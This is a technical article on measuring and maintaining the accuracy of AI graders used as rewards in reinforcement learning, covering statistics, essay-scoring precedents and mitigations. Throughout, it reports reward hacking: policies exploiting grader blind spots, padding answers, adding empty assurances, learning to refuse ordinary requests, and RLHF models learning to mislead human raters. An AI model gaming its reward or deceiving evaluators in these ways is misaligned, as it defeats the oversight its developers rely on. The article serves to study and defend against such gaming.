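Estimating an error rate of 10% to within 5 percentage points takes 138 outputs, or 864 to get within 2 points.

For the false-positive rate, all 138 outputs must be bad, and the developer doesn't know which outputs are bad until people have rated them. A better system produces bad outputs less often, so people have to rate more outputs to find 138 bad ones.

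| Share of outputs that are bad | Ratings needed to find 138 bad ones |
|---|---|
| 50% | 276 |
| 22% | about 630 |
| 5% | 2,760 |
| 1% | 13,800 |

Some errors are so serious that the developer wants evidence they almost never happen. If people find no errors among *n* outputs, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, or about 1% for 300 outputs. A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Even a good grader will have trouble passing this test, because if its true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, 300 outputs will contain at least one error 78% of the time.

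Detecting a large change takes far fewer ratings than measuring it precisely. Suppose the developer in the running example withdraws the grader if it accepts 6 or more of 20 bad answers. If the false-positive rate is still 10%, the developer will withdraw the grader by chance only about 1% of the time. If the rate has risen to 54%, as it did when blind-spot answers became half of all bad answers, the rule will detect the change 99% of the time. But it would detect a rise to 20% only about one time in five.

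Repeating the check also makes a false alarm more likely. Over 50 such checks, an unchanged grader would have a 43% chance of failing at least once. A sensible version of the rule would therefore suspend the grader after six false positives, and the developer would then collect enough ratings to decide whether to withdraw it permanently.

### Weighting the extra sample

A sample with extra high-scoring outputs doesn't represent the system's output as a whole, so the developer has to weight the results:

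overall share = sum over groups of (group's share of all outputs × share found in its sample)

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs. People rate 200 of the 1,000 with the highest scores and 200 of the other 9,000, and find that 30% of the first sample and 18% of the second are bad. Weighting each sample by its group's share of all outputs gives an overall estimate of 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 18% = 19.2% bad. Pooling the ratings would give 24%, which is too high because the highest-scoring outputs make up half of the ratings but only a tenth of the outputs. The higher rate of bad outputs in the highest-scoring group is also a warning, because those outputs should be the best.

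A simple random sample of 400 would give a margin of error of 3.9 points overall but about 14 points for the top tenth, because it would include only about 40 of those outputs. Oversampling the top tenth reduces its margin to 6 points and raises the overall margin to 4.8.

Error rates need the same treatment, and skipping it can hide a failure. Suppose the grader accepts 8,200 of 10,000 answers, and people rate 200 accepted and 200 rejected ones. They mark 29 of the accepted answers and 114 of the rejected ones as bad. Without weights, the false-positive rate appears to be 29/143, or 20%. But each accepted answer in the sample stands for 41 answers and each rejected one for only 9:

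false-positive rate = (29 × 41) / (29 × 41 + 114 × 9) ≈ 54%

### Correcting a pass rate

With known error rates, a developer can estimate the share of good outputs from the share that the grader accepts. The formula comes from epidemiology, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

share of good outputs = (acceptance rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

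The grader in the running example originally accepted 10% of bad answers and rejected 10% of good ones. If it accepts 82% of the trained model's answers, correcting for those error rates gives a share of good answers of (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 90%. But if the grader now accepts 54% of bad answers and still rejects 10% of good ones, the true share is (0.82 − 0.54) / 0.36, or about 78%. The estimate corrected with the old error rates is then 12 points too high, while the raw acceptance rate is only 4 points too high.

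Current error rates don't guarantee a precise estimate either. As a grader gets worse, the denominator shrinks, so small errors in the inputs have larger effects. With a false-positive rate of 54%, changing the false-negative rate from 10% to 5% lowers the estimate from 78% to 68%, and changing it to 15% raises the estimate to 90%. With the original false-positive rate of 10%, the same changes would produce estimates between 85% and 96%, a much narrower range.

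The grader's error rates also need to be measured separately for each system. In the earlier comparison of two prompts, the grader accepted 58% of prompt A's answers and 63% of prompt B's, with false-positive rates of 10% for A and 30% for B. Correcting each prompt's score with its own rates gives 60% for A and 55% for B, which correctly puts A ahead. Using A's rates for both would put B ahead by six points.

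The formula can also expose outdated error rates without new ratings. A grader that rejects 10% of good answers can't accept more than 90% of all answers, even if every one is good. If it accepts 95% of 1,000 answers, at least one error rate must have changed. The cause could be harmless, such as a model that has learned to write good answers in a style the grader recognizes, but the change is a reason to collect new ratings.

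### Getting more from each rating

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in the journal *Science* in 2023, combines many grader verdicts with a few human ratings. The grader scores all *N* outputs, and people rate a random sample of *n*. Counting a good or accepted output as 1 and any other as 0,

estimated share of good outputs = acceptance rate on all outputs + average of (human rating − grader verdict) on the rated sample

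In the example, the acceptance rate is 82%, and the human rating minus the grader's verdict would average about −4 points, so the estimate would be 78%. The method doesn't assume that the grader is accurate, but it needs a random sample of the current outputs and correct human ratings.

The grader's accuracy affects only how much the method helps. The standard error is

√[variance of verdicts / *N* + variance of (human rating − verdict) / *n*]

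and the table compares the 95% margins for 200 ratings and 10,000 graded answers.

| | Human ratings alone | Prediction-powered | Prediction-powered, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 50% good, false-positive rate 10% | ±6.9 points | ±4.5 points | ±4.2 points |
| Trained model, 78% good, false-positive rate 54% | ±5.8 points | ±6.2 points | ±5.3 points |

With the original model, the grader's verdicts help more than another 200 human ratings would, but with the trained model, the basic method does slightly worse than ignoring the grader. The tuned version gives the verdicts less weight when they are less informative, so it still helps a little.

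Neither method corrects individual scores. A developer can learn that 78% of the answers are good without learning which ones, so using the grader as a reward remains just as unsafe.

Metric Match, the subset-selection method of Unell and colleagues described earlier, can also reduce the number of ratings needed. In one medical example, it matched the accuracy of 50 randomly selected ratings with only 25. At five minutes per rating and $500 an hour, that saves about $1,042.

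Metric Match beat random selection in 84% of comparisons when the researchers averaged errors over 40 trials, but in only 54% of individual trials, so the benefit in any single study is smaller than the averages suggest. Unlike random selection, it doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate, and it estimates correlations and similar coefficients, not the false-positive rate. After optimization, there is also a risk that the models guiding the selection share the grader's blind spots, in which case their scores won't help find a subset that reveals those blind spots.

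### The precedent of essay scoring

Ellis Page wrote about "the imminence of grading essays by computer" in 1966, and testing organizations now have decades of experience checking automated scores against human ones. Much of the current practice goes back to *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, a 2012 paper by Williamson, Xi and Breyer from the testing company ETS. It treats agreement with human scores as one of five kinds of evidence. The others are whether the scoring method suits the purpose of the test, how the scores relate to independent measures, whether they generalize across tasks and test forms, and how they affect the population and its subgroups. The framework also covers maintenance as scoring systems change.

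Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, set out the thresholds that testing programs took from it:

- Quadratic weighted kappa, or correlation, between automated and human scores is at least 0.70.
- Kappa is less than 0.10 below the kappa between two human raters.
- The average automated and human scores differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

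The reasoning behind 0.70 is that a correlation of that size accounts for about half of the variance in scores. But passing these tests isn't always enough. Casabianca and colleagues describe one test item with a kappa of 0.86 and an average difference of 0.01, both excellent. On their preferred measure it scored only 0.25 out of 1. That measure compares automated scores with a response's "true score", the average it would get from many human raters:

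proportional reduction in error = 1 − (average squared difference from the true score) / (variance of true scores)

Unlike kappa, this measure doesn't fall because individual human ratings are noisy, but estimating it requires some responses with two human ratings.

ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* explains why it isn't enough for a machine to agree with a human rater as closely as two human raters agree with each other. If a testing program assigns raters at random, differences between two raters' scores can be related to test takers' characteristics only by chance. But a machine may make the same kind of mistake every time, so the differences between its scores and a person's can be systematically related to those characteristics. ETS therefore recommends further evidence, including checks that the machine doesn't give high scores to nonsense.

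Texas revalidates its automated scoring engine on current answers. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the engine scored 9.7 million answers from that spring's reading and writing tests, and people also scored 28% of them. These included a random sample of about 10% of all answers, along with unusual answers and those the engine scored with low confidence. The human scorers didn't see the engine's scores, and their scores became final. Staff reviewed agreement every day. The contractor then retrained the engine on some of the current answers and rescored everything.

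On the full random sample, every item met the agency's criteria. For short answers, the engine matched the final human score 87.1% of the time on average, and two human scorers matched each other 84.8% of the time. An earlier, smaller sample had made one item look worse than it did on the full sample and another look better. A tenth-grade item failed on the smaller sample but passed on the full one. On a third-grade item, the engine was too lenient by 0.06 standard deviations on the smaller sample and by 0.13, close to the limit, on the full one.

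These figures exclude answers that the engine or the human scorers marked as unusual. This is reasonable for measuring how well the engine applies the rubric to ordinary answers, but for an optimized AI system, the unusual outputs may matter most.

School districts can also ask Texas for a human rescore. In 2025, more than a third of the exams that Dallas submitted came back with higher scores, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, from the educators' association ATPE, puts the figure at 85% for the city's third-grade tests. The district chose which exams to submit, so these percentages aren't error rates for the engine. Rescoring would also change many human-assigned scores, since two human scorers disagreed on 32% of the answers to one Texas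 item. But ordinary disagreement can't easily explain the 85%, because random differences should lower scores as well as raise them. Appeals like these can point to a problem, which should then be measured on a random sample.

In *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026) tested the New Zealand exam authority's own essay grader on essays from a live 2025 exam, which limits their conclusions to similar essays. Average weighted kappa was 0.72, compared with about 0.6 for two human markers in other research, and the review called the performance strong and reliable. The results are more mixed by the ETS thresholds. Seven of the 16 combinations of task and criterion had a kappa below 0.70, and in four the grader's average score differed from the human markers' by more than 0.15 standard deviations. In the worst case, the grader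 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter.

People had marked only the essays close to the pass mark. These essays are more alike than essays in general, which tends to lower kappa, so some of the shortfall may come from the sample. Checking only borderline essays also misses bad essays that the grader scored far above the pass mark, and a policy trained on the grader's scores would tend to produce outputs like these. The check still makes sense when an error could change whether a student passes.

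The reviewers calculated agreement within groups defined by gender, ethnicity and socioeconomic status, and compared the gaps between groups in human scores with those in automated scores. An AI developer could do the same for languages, topics or types of request. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) recommends that reports on language-model judges include results for such subsets of the data, along with tests for known biases and a record of how the grading ran.

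Essay scoring is a better precedent for drift than for exploitation. Students may learn what an engine rewards, but they don't receive its score on thousands of drafts and adjust after each one. The Texas procedure shows that an organization can sample, rate and recalibrate at scale, but it hasn't been tested on a writer trained directly against the engine.

### Checks that use only models

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes Google's three-part guidance from October 2026 on auditing language-model judges. Google advises teams to test whether a judge scores the same output consistently, compare it with human experts using chance-corrected statistics, and run at least two different models on the same outputs.

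The third part is the weakest substitute for human ratings. Google suggests that comparing models can help spot a decline in quality without immediate human review. Disagreement between models is easy to detect and is a reason to start a new study. Agreement is much less reassuring after training, because several models can overrate the same policy's outputs, as happened with the policy that learned to refuse ordinary requests.

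### When optimized outputs mislead people

Revalidation assumes that human raters recognize bad outputs, but training can undermine that assumption too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects human approval. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer, and the researchers checked the answers against known solutions. Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18.3 points on programming tasks. In the experiment described above, Zhou later found a similar effect on model graders that were not used in training.

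When human raters make the same errors as the grader, the grader looks more accurate than it is. Suppose 2,222 of the trained model's 10,000 answers are bad and the grader accepts 1,200 of those, a false-positive rate of 54%. If the raters miss half of these 1,200 but catch every other bad answer, they will label only 1,622 answers as bad, of which the grader accepted 600. The measured false-positive rate would then be 37%, and 84% of the answers would appear to be good when the true figure is 78%. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

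Comparing the raters with one another won't reveal the problem, because the same answer can fool two people. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* makes the general point that agreement statistics can't establish how much error raters make or what type it is. Testing companies address this by using answers that experts have already scored, which Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* calls validity responses. The company mixes them in with ordinary work and compares each rater's scores with the experts' scores.

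A developer can do the same with outputs from the optimized model. Where an exact check exists, such as a software test or a known answer, the developer can use it to label the outputs and then measure how often raters accept convincing but wrong answers. The outputs should be recent, because raters who easily spot the original model's mistakes may still miss the optimized model's.

Giving raters more time, expertise and tools also helps when they can find the flaw by looking something up. In the running example, a rater with five minutes and no search engine may well accept an invented source, while one who has to open every citation will not. These remedies help less with tasks such as judging a research plan, where even experts may not know the right answer. For such tasks, revalidation can show that people still approve of the outputs, but their approval is weaker evidence of quality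 after training than before.

### Cost and timing

Unell and colleagues use a rate of $500 an hour for medical experts. At that rate, with five minutes per rating, finding 138 bad answers would cost about $26,000 if 22% of outputs are bad. Finding the 20 needed for the first stage of the withdrawal rule would cost about $3,800. Checking every citation would take longer and cost more. A developer can afford to run the small test fairly often and save the large one for when the small test fails or a release depends on the result.

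Even frequent tests can come too late. In the experiments with planted biases, the step at which exploitation began varied by hundreds, and most biases spread widely within 100 steps after that. A developer who collected ratings every 200 steps could find no exploitation at one check and widespread exploitation at the next, and one who collected them monthly would miss the entire run.

Triggers tied to training progress are therefore more useful than dates. Possible triggers include a fixed number of steps, a set distance from the original model measured by KL divergence, a sudden increase in answer length, or an acceptance rate above the maximum that the known error rates allow. All of these take little compute to calculate at every step, but none is sufficient alone. In the worked example, the acceptance-rate trigger would not have fired, because the grader accepted 82% of answers and its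 maximum was 90%, yet its false-positive rate had risen to 54%. Checks at fixed numbers of steps are a useful backup for such cases.

Human ratings may take days to arrive, and training can continue for hundreds of steps in that time. A developer who saves checkpoints doesn't have to pause training, because they can still use the ratings to choose which checkpoint to release. But the ratings apply only to the checkpoint whose outputs people rated.

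## Limiting exploitation while the grader is in use

Between human checks, a developer can monitor the policy with a second grader, make the reward harder to exploit, or limit how far training goes. Researchers have mostly tested these measures against another model's scores instead of human ratings, so a measure that seems to work may only have steered the policy towards errors both models make.

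### A grader kept out of training

The simplest safeguard is a second grader whose scores never enter the reward. *Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference, which costs about 20 times as much. Every 20 training steps, both graders scored the policy's answers to held-out prompts. The medical prompts came from the hard subset of HealthBench.

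The training grader's score and the reference score both rose at first. For an 8-billion-parameter medical policy, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to as much as 44 points. In science, the reference score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

The gap between the two graders' scores proves little alone, because one grader may be stricter. The divergence is better evidence of exploitation, because a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. Two scores that rise together are less informative, since a policy can exploit both graders, as the one that learned to refuse ordinary requests did.

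If a developer uses the second grader only to choose among 30 checkpoints, this selects only weakly for outputs that exploit the grader's errors. If the developer adds its scores to the reward, the policy can learn to exploit this grader too, and the developer needs another one for monitoring.

### When a second grader adds evidence

In the running example, a second grader from another company may also accept an invented source if it only reads the answer. A grader that opens every citation could catch the problem even if it used the same language model as the first. What matters is whether the two graders make the same mistakes, which researchers summarize as an effective number of graders:

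effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation between the graders' errors)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, and the most common answer among 100 people served as the reference label. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent graders. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent graders. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Ambiguous sentences don't seem to be the main reason the panel did worse than independent graders would have, because human disagreement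 explained at most 14% of that shortfall.

Choosing graders from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of models on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. A GPT, a Claude and a Grok model picked the better answer 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent graders. Three Gemini models counted as 1.6. The errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of graders from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the GPT, Claude and Grok panel.

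Wrong benchmark labels may account for part of the high correlation among frontier models' errors. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and each grader independently makes a real mistake on 5% of items. Graders that judge a mislabelled item correctly would all be marked wrong on it, so the graders' errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed their estimate, but they tested this on weaker models, whose frequent real mistakes would hide the effect.

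Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone can't settle the matter. They treat each score, after correcting for overall strictness, as a sum:

score = true quality + error shared by all graders + the grader's own error

Averaging graders' scores reduces their individual errors but not the error they share, and disagreement between graders reveals only the individual errors. If an answer were one point better than assumed and the shared error one point lower, every grader would give the same score. Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or an exact check. Random noise in that evidence, such as wrong labels, also looks like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside measures that work differently, so that their errors are unlikely to coincide.

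### Panels and stronger graders in the reward

Developers can also put several graders into the reward, hoping that the policy can't fool them all. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested this on grade-school mathematics, using an exact check of the answers as the reference. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from its own judgments of whether its answers were correct. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as with training on the known answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to repeat its final answer and add empty assurances that it must be right.

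Averaging the judgments of four models, one of them the policy itself, made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. Giving the grader the correct answer for some prompts worked better. Accuracy stayed stable with answers for 10% of prompts and declined only slightly with answers for 1%. This is promising where a few tasks have known answers, but open-ended tasks often have no single correct answer.

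A stronger grader greatly reduced undeserved credit in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, though a model's size is a poor guide to its strength as a grader. On medical answers, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the majority of their three-model panel on 90.4% of criteria, nearly as often as the 120-billion-parameter version (92.1%). A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed on only 61.9%, because it marked far too many criteria as met. These reference labels came from models. Even a perfect grader would reward bad answers if the rubric did, so the next three measures change the rubric or the way it produces a score.

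### Hiding part of the rubric

A policy can exploit a criterion most easily when the grader rewards that criterion at every step. *Rubric Dropout* therefore hides a new random part of each rubric, often 30% or 50%, at every step. The grader scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The method needs no extra grading.

The table gives the reference score, in percent, averaged over steps 400 to 600. The last column gives the highest score at any checkpoint of the run with the full rubric.

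| Policy and task | Full rubric | 30% hidden | 50% hidden | Best checkpoint, full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With half of the criteria hidden, the larger science policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 under the full rubric. Stopping the full-rubric run at its best checkpoint would have worked better in all four cases, although that checkpoint's score is slightly inflated because it is the highest of 30 noisy scores. Hiding criteria is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop. Hiding 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than hiding none.

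Rubrics often state the same requirement twice. If the developer hides each criterion separately with 50% probability, both copies are hidden only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides the whole group at once. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than hiding criteria separately in all six reported comparisons.

Most of these gains are hard to distinguish from variation between runs. The researchers repeated only the 4-billion-parameter medical runs with half of the criteria hidden. When they hid criteria separately, the two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, the second no better than the full-rubric result. Block Dropout scored 25.1 and 25.9, so it did worse in the first pair of runs and better in the second. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing. But the reference was always Claude applying a rubric, so these results can't show whether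 the answers improved in ways the rubrics leave out.

### Grouping criteria that belong together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, attributes part of the damage to adding up points, which lets a policy make up for a missed emergency with easy advice. If a rubric for a medical emergency has ten one-point criteria, an answer that meets all of them except the instruction to seek urgent care still gets 90% of the reward.

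The researchers measured this incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A policy could therefore increase its reward by replacing the most important advice with a mention of something irrelevant.

Their alternative, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each rubric into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

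reward = (total weight of fully met groups) / (total weight of all groups)

If the urgent-care instruction belongs to a group of four, the answer in the example now earns 60%, and advice on other subjects can't restore the missing points. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, such as one that gives no credit if the answer delays urgent care. Recommending a needless high-risk test lowered the score by 5.8 points under the new reward but did not lower it under the summed reward.

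The researchers scored the trained policies on coverage (the share of rubric points earned) and appropriateness (whether an answer suits the user, according to physicians' criteria). The 4-billion-parameter results are averages of three runs per method.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Summed criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Grouped criteria, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
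| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping clearly helped, but asking the grader for one overall score worked just as well, so strict grouping may not be necessary. Every trained policy still gave much less appropriate answers than the untrained model. Because points add up across groups, padding can still raise the score, and ProRubric's answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's.

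DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and applied the physicians' criteria, but using a different model to write the groups changed appropriateness by less than two points. When GPT-5.6-luna applied the same criteria, it also scored every grouped or overall reward above the summed one, but it scored plain grouping above ProRubric. The two graders gave opposite results on whether training with ProRubric had helped. When they compared medical answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model's answer in 67% of pairs, excluding ties, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%.

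The most appropriate answers came from a model trained without reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned it on published answers, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric. It scored 66.3 on appropriateness and matched ProRubric on HealthBench, but its MedQA accuracy fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. Using a rubric to filter training data may therefore be safer than using it as a reward, at least for this kind of task.

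### Repairing the rubric before training

An exposure audit covers only the patterns that someone has thought to test. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate the search with a method called RubricArmor, published in October. It repeats these steps for each prompt:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should satisfy the rubric but contains a serious flaw.
2. The grader checks that the answer earns full marks, and a separate quality judge confirms the flaw.
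3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The grader checks that the flawed answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria have survived.

The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three consecutive rounds produce no accepted change. In one example, a rubric required only that the answer name the capital of France, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia earned full marks. The repaired rubric also requires the correct location.

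On nine sets of answer pairs, repairing the rubrics raised the share of pairs in which the better answer scored higher, from 70.1% to 77.1%. The best competing method reached 74.0%. Writing out the flawed answers was important, because a version that only described possible flaws reached 71.7%. The gain also depended on which model wrote and repaired the rubrics, ranging from 0.9 to 11.5 percentage points across five models on JudgeBench.

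The evidence that repair prevents exploitation is weaker. The researchers trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 prompts, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the Arena-Hard score was 56.7, compared with 52.0 for unrepaired rubrics and 50.8 before training. But GPT-4.1 judged these results, and on the same benchmark it had rewarded the policy that refused ordinary requests. The study also didn't track whether the training score diverged from a reference score. Within RubricArmor, one language model serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so the method may miss flaws that the model can't recognize. A policy in training could still exploit them, since it can stumble on any answer the grader accepts.

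### Stopping early

If quality rises before it falls, a developer can limit the damage by stopping near the peak. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes stopping after a set number of consecutive declines in a separate evaluation and keeping the best checkpoint. Waiting for several declines prevents one noisy result from ending a good run. The self-internalization gap could provide a similar signal without a second grader.

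Early stopping can work only if the evaluation measures what is going wrong. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps of new medical runs with summed criteria. A developer who monitored appropriateness would have stopped almost immediately and gained very little, while one who monitored coverage would have judged the run successful. If the policy has learned to fool the reference, the checkpoint with the highest reference score may be one of the worst.

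Rentschler and Roberts could have used an exact check to stop early and avoid the collapse, but they note that the grader would have remained just as exploitable. There is little evidence from human raters, because the experts who rated research plans saw only the checkpoint kept by early stopping.

### Staying close to the starting model

Developers often limit how far a policy can move by subtracting a penalty from its reward:

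penalized reward = grader score − β × KL divergence from the starting model

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model, where the original agreement study is more relevant. Most of the evidence suggests that this does not prevent exploitation. Liu and colleagues tried four values of β, from 0.001 to 0.1, on a Llama policy trained with their 14-billion-parameter direct-scoring grader. Measured with the reference model, the policy exploited the grader about as much at every value as it did with no penalty.

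The trade-off is clearer in the medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was again the reference, and each cell gives appropriateness, then coverage.

| β | Summed criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0, 32.1 | 36.8, 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8, 28.8 | 36.9, 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9, 27.7 | 48.0, 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3, 28.4 | 53.6, 28.4 |

With summed criteria, small penalties reduced what the policy learned without making its answers more appropriate. The largest penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the policy close to the untrained model, which scored 54.1 and 26.6. The penalty worked better with ProRubric, where the policy's answers at a β of 0.01 were almost as appropriate as those of the summed-criteria policy at 0.04 and had about two points more coverage.

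How the policy moves away from the starting model may matter, as well as how far it moves. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) describes training in which the current policy periodically replaces the starting model in the penalty. In theory, *k* such stages should lead to the same policy as one stage with a penalty *k* times weaker. The two methods reached similar scores on the training reward model, but training in stages scored significantly higher on the separate reward that the study treats as true quality.
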